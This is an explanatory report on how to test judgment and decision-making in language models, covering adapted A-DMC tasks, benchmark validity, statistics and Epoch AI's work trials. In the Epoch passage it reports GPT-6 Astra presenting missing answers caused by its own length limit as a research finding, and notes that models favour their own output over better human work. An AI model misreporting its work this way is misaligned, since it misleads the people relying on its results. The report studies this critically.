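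In a related reply to the criticism of human tests, Lin argues that a missing factor structure may mean the method is unsuitable rather than that the model lacks the quality. Free writing or choices in realistic scenarios might reveal a pattern that agree-or-disagree questions miss. Lin would keep the core of a human concept but change its content and name. In a model, "conscientiousness" can't mean effortful self-discipline, but a researcher could measure how consistently the model organises its answers and call this a "response-organization tendency".

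There is good evidence that a model's score depends on the format of the test. Contreras describes a study in which Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 5 out of 5 on a scenario. In Contreras's own data, the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on scenario questions about the same qualities, with an average correlation of −.07.

These results don't show which format is right, though. Scenario answers must also predict behaviour, and Contreras says that such answers narrowed the gap in earlier research but didn't close it. Lin agrees with Sühr and colleagues that any test needs new evidence before researchers use it on models. They disagree mainly about whether human concepts are a good place to start.

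### Performance tasks such as those in A-DMC

The problems with self-description mostly don't apply to A-DMC, the battery of decision tasks for adults. A model can't improve its score on Applying Decision Rules by describing itself as logical. The Under/Overconfidence task does use a kind of self-description, the model's stated confidence, but compares it with the number of right answers.

But performance tasks have other weaknesses. Anyone who always picks the same answer gets full marks on the Resistance to Framing task, so a model that chooses options by their position, as Gemma 3 1B seems to have done, could get full marks this way.

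Small changes in wording can also greatly change a model's score. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise that someone held a false belief. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it, which suggests that the original score did not reflect a general understanding of beliefs.

A question's format can also hide an ability. In another study that Lin describes, GPT-4 did badly when asked whether a character who made a tactless remark knew that it would hurt. It did well when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. Apparently it did badly on the first question because it avoided definite answers when it wasn't certain.

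Whether a researcher needs measurement invariance depends on the claim. If a model gives different medical advice when "90% survive" becomes "10% die", the inconsistency is a fault whether or not the test measures the same thing in models and people. But a researcher does need invariance to claim that a model resists framing as well as the average adult, because the same score might reflect something different in the model.

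Combining the tasks into one index of competence is even harder. Correlations between people's scores on the tasks support A-DMC's index, but models' scores may not correlate in the same way. The evidence that high scorers have fewer evictions and speeding tickets doesn't apply to language models either, because they don't rent homes or drive.

Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to professional exams. When a person passes a bar exam, we can reasonably infer some skills that the exam doesn't test directly, such as knowing not to invent a precedent. The same inference is unsafe for a model. They mention a judge who sanctioned three American lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

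### The same problem in AI benchmarks

Tests written for AI often have similar faults. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only about half presented evidence of construct validity. They traced the problem to how researchers define and choose their tasks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

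More than a third of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed took material from human exams or other existing sources, which can make the results misleading. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The review probably overstates how many benchmarks had good evidence of validity, because it also counted papers that merely argued that their design was realistic. The reviewers' judgments were fairly subjective. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review covered only conference papers up to 2024, so it may have missed important benchmarks from AI companies.

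Even a comparison between two models can lack measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law could therefore raise a model's average considerably, but it would be odd to call the model more intelligent as a result. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and tracking progress, but object to treating the scores as measurements of a general quality such as intelligence.

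In a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to identify the abilities behind benchmark scores, using the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, resembling general intelligence, that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. But model size alone explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

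Kearns argued that the factor was mainly a stand-in for size, and developed a method that includes size in the analysis and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, levelling off near the maximum. With this method, three main factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interpreted them as simple listing and parsing, reasoning with some common sense, and keeping track of several steps.

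However, the S-shaped curve seems to have caused this change, because a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors. The split therefore doesn't show that the dominant factor was only size. The new method predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks somewhat better than an existing method (average squared error of 1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Still, the strong link with size means that a test of judgment might mostly rank models by how large they are.

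Another approach is to rate questions by how much they demand of abilities such as reasoning and specialised knowledge. ADeLe, a set of ability scales published in *Nature* in 2026, does this, then estimates a model's ability from the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Suppose a model fails medical questions that need obscure facts but little reasoning, and passes those that need difficult reasoning about familiar facts. An overall medical score would hide this difference, while separate scales would show that the model lacks knowledge. The ratings can still mislead if the model saw the questions in training, since it may then need only memory to answer a question rated as demanding difficult reasoning.

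## Comparing the tests and adapting a human battery for models

Researchers have tested many parts of judgment, but there is often no evidence that a test that works in people also works in models. The table compares nine kinds of test.

| Test | Component tested | What counts as right | Evidence in people | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimating probabilities | What happens | Accuracy in one season predicts the next (.70) | Best systems roughly match top forecasters |
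| A-DMC | Six decision skills | Mostly logic and probability | Correlates .29 with life outcomes | Results for separate tasks only |
| Superforecaster surveys | Coherence, words for uncertainty | Bayes' rule, consistent readings | Superforecasters do better on most tasks | None |
| CART and similar tests | Avoiding reasoning errors | Logic, probability, facts | Total correlates .695 with verbal ability | Some perfect scores, perhaps partly memorised |
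| Framing pairs | Framing resistance | Same answer to equivalent wordings | A-DMC version did not predict life outcomes | Results conflict |
| Situational judgment tests | Social judgment | Experts' preferred response | Correlate .20 to .30 with job performance | High scores, no check against behaviour |
| Wise-reasoning ratings | Weighing other views and uncertainty | Raters' criteria | Some link with cooperation | Small trial without an answer key |
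| Escalation experiments | Deferral | Lowest expected cost | Little | Models ask less when told they are more accurate |
| Personality questionnaires | Self-described traits | No right answer | Answers form five groups | Self-descriptions barely match behaviour |

Nobody has yet shown that a model with a higher score on any of these tests does better work, and evidence from humans can't show this for models.

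The tests also differ in how easily someone could dispute the right answers. A tester can check forecasts against what happened, and most A-DMC answers against the rules of probability. The right answers for perspective-taking and deferral depend on what people want and how bad mistakes would be, so a tester has to consult experts or make assumptions about how bad each mistake is. Framing results are harder to dispute than results for the other skills that forecasting scores miss, because a tester only has to compare a model's answers with each other.

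### Giving the A-DMC tasks to a model

The A-DMC is a good starting point for a broader test because most of its tasks don't need experts to supply the answers. A search of the preprint site arXiv found no study that gave a language model the whole battery, but the search would have missed work published only in a psychology journal. The closest published work may be Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, which included the framing and sunk-cost tasks.

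Applying Decision Rules is the easiest task to adapt. Software can fill a table with random ratings, choose a rule and calculate the answer, so no model can have seen the question before. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues note that people make more mistakes when rules are complex or there are many options, and a tester can use both to make the questions harder. For example, the tester could list 40 flats and ask for the cheapest within half an hour of work, unless one with a garden costs at most £50 more. But such problems require only careful calculation, so the task will probably rank models much as a general ability test would.

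Under/Overconfidence also needs only new statements, but they must be hard enough for models to get some wrong. A model that answers everything correctly with 100% confidence gets full marks, but the test doesn't show whether it can spot its own mistakes. The original 34 statements are also too few. If a perfectly calibrated model is 75% sure of every answer, luck will typically move its percentage of right answers about 7 points away from 75%. With 500 statements, the typical difference is about 2 points, and a tester can easily use that many because fatigue doesn't limit how many a model can answer.

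For Resistance to Framing, the tester needs new pairs of questions with the same structure. In one original question, which UBC Sauder reproduces, a pesticide threatens 1,200 endangered animals. Option A saves 600 for certain, while Option B has a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. Both save 600 on average. A new pair could describe library books threatened by a flood, with different numbers, and could put "exactly" before the number saved for certain so that nobody reads it as a minimum.

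The task also needs pairs in which the facts change, to catch models that give the same answer to everything. Suppose a model's rating on the six-point scale moves by 0.5 points when only the wording changes, by 0.3 when the tester repeats the same wording, and by 2.5 when Option A saves 300 fewer books. This model responds to the facts and is only slightly affected by the wording. A model that always answers "3" would show no change in any of the three cases and fail the test.

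Recognizing Social Norms needs new reference data. The original questions are about "people your age", but a model has no age or peers, so the tester must name a population and survey it. With 400 respondents, each percentage in the survey has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, so behaviours with similar percentages could end up in the wrong order.

A better version would survey two groups, such as people under 30 and people over 60, and score how well the model predicts the differences between them. Suppose 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older group think it is sometimes OK to ignore a friend's phone call. A model that predicts 45% for both groups has the right average but gets no credit because it predicts no difference. This would make the task a much better test of perspective-taking, because a model could not score well by predicting general norms alone.

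Consistency in Risk Perception assumes that the test-taker can have a car accident or be burgled. The simplest solution is to describe a person and ask the model about that person's risks. The same rules of probability apply, but the task no longer measures how test-takers judge their own risks. A closer match would use something that can go wrong for a model. For example, its estimated probability of an error in its first three answers shouldn't be higher than its estimate for its first ten.

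Resistance to Sunk Costs has a similar problem. One original question asks whether the test-taker would finish a large dessert when already full, which makes little sense for a model. The tester could instead ask the model to advise someone else, but people may find it easier to advise a friend to give up than to give up themselves, and a model's advice may likewise differ from its own choices.

A test of the model's own behaviour would put the model partway through a job. Suppose an agent has been repairing a program, and finishing with its current method will take 100 more steps. It then finds a method that will take 90. The agent should switch whether it has taken 20 steps so far or 500, so the tester can vary that number and see whether the choice changes. The prompt must state how many steps remain, because an agent could otherwise reasonably assume that the repair is nearly finished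 after 500 steps.

### Tasks for perspective-taking and deferral

Even with these changes, the battery would barely test whether a model considers what a particular person knows. A tester could add pairs of cases that differ in one detail. Suppose a model moves a meeting from 3 p.m. to 2 p.m. Maya received the email about the change in one version but was not on the mailing list in the other. The model should contact her only in the second. A third version could change something irrelevant, such as the name of the room, to detect models that react to any change.

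The right answer here follows from the facts, so it doesn't require a panel of experts. The method works less well when people want different things, for example if Maya would rather miss the meeting than move her lunch. Those cases still need the opinions of the people affected, or of experts who know them well.

For deferral, the tester needs cases in which asking for help is worth its cost and cases in which it isn't. The tester can run each case with and without help, and then compare the model's costs with those of the better of two simple policies, always asking and never asking:

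Deferral score = (cost of better simple policy − model's cost) / (cost of better simple policy − lowest possible cost)

Suppose always asking costs £10 per case, never asking costs £12.50, and the lowest possible cost is £7.50. A model whose decisions cost £8.50 scores (10 − 8.50) / (10 − 7.50) = 0.6. Always asking scores 0 and never asking scores −1, so a model can't earn a good score by being extremely cautious or extremely confident.

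A humility questionnaire would take much less work but is a poor substitute. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared models with experts on decisions about support for people with such disorders. On a self-report measure of intellectual humility, the models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, but these scores were unrelated to how consistent the decisions were. The models' scores varied very little, with a standard deviation of 2.0 compared with 8.1 for the experts. This would make a link hard to detect among the models, but it also makes the questionnaire of little use for choosing between them.

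### Running the test

Before testing, the researcher has to decide whether the score will describe the underlying model or the model with a particular prompt and tools. A model with a calculator will do better on decision rules, and a prompt that says "ask if unsure" will change how often it defers. A company that wants to know how its customer-service agent will behave should test that agent with its usual prompt and tools. A researcher who wants to compare the underlying models should give them all the same simple prompt and no tools.

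*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes one such standard procedure. Every model gets the same instructions, which cover the answer format, how to relate the questions to itself as an AI, and what information it may use. It then answers the questions one at a time in a fixed order, in both Chinese and English, and repeats the whole battery in several independent runs.

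A fixed order makes the comparison between models fairer, but it hides any effect of the order. Changing the order between runs would show whether order matters. Paired questions need separate sessions, because a model that can see its first answer can repeat it. On the risk task, a model that has just given a 15% chance of an accident only has to subtract 15 from 100 to give a consistent chance of avoiding one.

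Repeated runs reduce the noise in a score, but adding questions often helps more. Suppose a model's framing shift has a standard deviation of 1 point between pairs and 1 point between runs of the same pair. The table shows the typical error in the model's average shift.

| Pairs of questions | Runs per pair | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 56 | 1 | 0.19 |

Twenty runs of the original 14 pairs require five times as many answers as one run of 56 pairs and still give a less precise result. The extra runs don't help if the 14 pairs happen to be unusually easy. However, a few repeats are necessary to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

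The way A-DMC combines task scores also needs to change. It measures each person against the average of the sample, so adding ten weak models to a study would raise every other model's score. Fixed scales would avoid this, and separate scores for each task would show whether a model that calculates well also defers sensibly.

The researcher needs human norms (scores from a known group of people) only to compare models with people. For new questions, the researcher would need to recruit new human participants and give them the same instructions as the models, as in Li and colleagues' games. Even the original battery doesn't support a precise claim about the average adult, since Bruine de Bruin and colleagues list nationally representative samples and national norms among the work still to do. The comparison would also require measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same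 thing in the same way in people and models.

### How many models a study needs

A study of people can recruit hundreds of participants, but there are far fewer leading models. Suppose a researcher tests 25 independent models and finds a correlation of .50 between battery scores and the quality of their work. The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval starts by converting the correlation r to a different scale:

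z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of .50, z is 0.549. The margin of error is 1.96 / √(25 − 3) = 0.418, so the interval for z runs from 0.131 to 0.967. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from .13 to .75, so the true correlation could be anything from weak to very strong. The table shows how the interval depends on the number of models.

| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of .50 |
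|---|---|
| 6 | −.52 to .93 |
| 12 | −.10 to .83 |
| 25 | .13 to .75 |
| 50 | .26 to .68 |
| 100 | .34 to .63 |

Models from the same family are not independent, because they share training data and methods, and developers often train one model on another's outputs. If the 25 models came from five families and the members of each family behaved identically, the study would have only five independent observations.

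The usual case lies between these extremes. Suppose the 25 models come from five families of five, and the similarity within families is 0.7 for both battery scores and work quality, on a scale where 1 means identical. The 25 models then provide roughly as much information as 25 / (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about eight, independent models. The interval would include zero. Adding a sixth model from one of these families would help much less than adding one from a new developer.

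Researchers can partly avoid this problem by changing one model instead of comparing many. They could train a model to resist framing, train a copy on something unrelated, and compare the two on new tasks. If only the first improved, that would be good evidence that resisting framing helps with those tasks, at least for that model. The training might also improve other skills, so the researchers would need to compare the models' general ability and forecasting too.

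### Testing whether the battery adds anything

The decisive test is whether the battery predicts good work better than existing measures do. The A-DMC passed a similar test in people, with life outcomes in place of work. For models, the equivalent calculation would be:

Work quality = a + b₁ × general capability + b₂ × forecast accuracy + b₃ × battery score + error

The researcher estimates the four constants from the data. If b₃ is reliably above zero, the battery contains useful information that the other two measures lack. The researcher should then check whether including the battery improves predictions for model families left out of the estimation. All the measures should use the same version of each model, because a forecasting system that combines web search with several models differs from any one of those models.

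A battery's high correlation with work quality is not enough. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a researcher has two batteries and controls only for general capability, which correlates .80 with work quality.

| | Correlation with work | Correlation with capability | Correlation with work, controlling for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | .60 | .70 | .09 |
| Battery B | .50 | .30 | .45 |

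Battery B adds a lot and Battery A adds almost nothing, although Battery A looks better at first. Even for Battery B, an 80% chance of detecting the contribution would require nearly 40 independent models.

Errors in the capability measure can also make a useless battery look valuable. Suppose work quality and a benchmark index each correlate .90 with true capability, while the battery measures only capability and correlates .80 with it. If all the errors are unrelated, the battery will still correlate .34 with work quality after the researcher controls for the index, because two imperfect measures of capability predict work quality better than one does. The researcher therefore needs several measures of general capability, or a statistical method that allows for errors in the index.

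### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

The calculation also needs a good measure of work quality. One candidate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress and has tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

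Epoch graded the results against the standards it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch treats anything below 100% as a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

Some of these mistakes were failures of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, although its own limit had caused them. An accurate forecaster could make the same mistake, because forecasting benchmarks don't test experiment design.

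The November round covered newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor at deferring to others.

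The results are especially useful alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, the organisation's measure of general capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, give the index's November figures. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2.

| Round | Model | Capabilities index | Average work score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
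| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 174 | 65% |

The two November models have the same general capability score but differ by 17 points in the quality of their work. A good test of judgment might show that better judgment explains the gap, but the cause could also be a better sense of graphic design, more training on office tasks, or luck. In a trial of 11 equally weighted tasks, one complete failure lowers the average by 9 points.

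Six models are also far too few for the calculation above, and scores from the two rounds may not be comparable. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and continuing to drop tasks would hide some of the models' progress. The trial is therefore a good template for a larger study but can't settle the question by itself.

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

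Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported that the model scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra also tie on the Epoch index, at 169. Three models are too few to prove much, but among them general capability and work quality rise together, which would leave less of the difference in work quality for a test of judgment to explain.

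### LegalBench2 and contested quality

Many professional decisions can't be marked against a fixed list of requirements. Guha's *LegalBench2* is a benchmark for legal work of this kind. Guha argues that legal answers are often better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which is better. Lawyers use the word "judgment" for the ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

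The benchmark covers litigation, business transactions, arbitration, legal education and free legal help, among other areas. Several experienced attorneys compare responses in pairs, and their preferences determine the ranking. Guha's abstract doesn't report model scores or how often the attorneys agreed.

That agreement matters because a majority vote doesn't always produce a clear ranking. Suppose three attorneys compare drafts A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the vote has no winner. Guha suggests a separate leaderboard for each attorney, which would preserve this disagreement.

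Disagreement among the attorneys also limits how well any test can predict their rankings. If the reliability of their combined scores were .49, even a perfect measure of what their judgments have in common would correlate only .70 with those scores. A researcher should therefore report the reliability and check whether the battery predicts most attorneys' rankings or only those of a few who like the same style. Controlling for length would also help, because length can sway raters.

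Guha also proposes building AI judges that reproduce the attorneys' preferences, which would make scoring enough models much cheaper. But Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI judge might favour responses from its own model family. Researchers would need to compare the judge's choices with the attorneys' separately for each family before using it to test a judgment battery.
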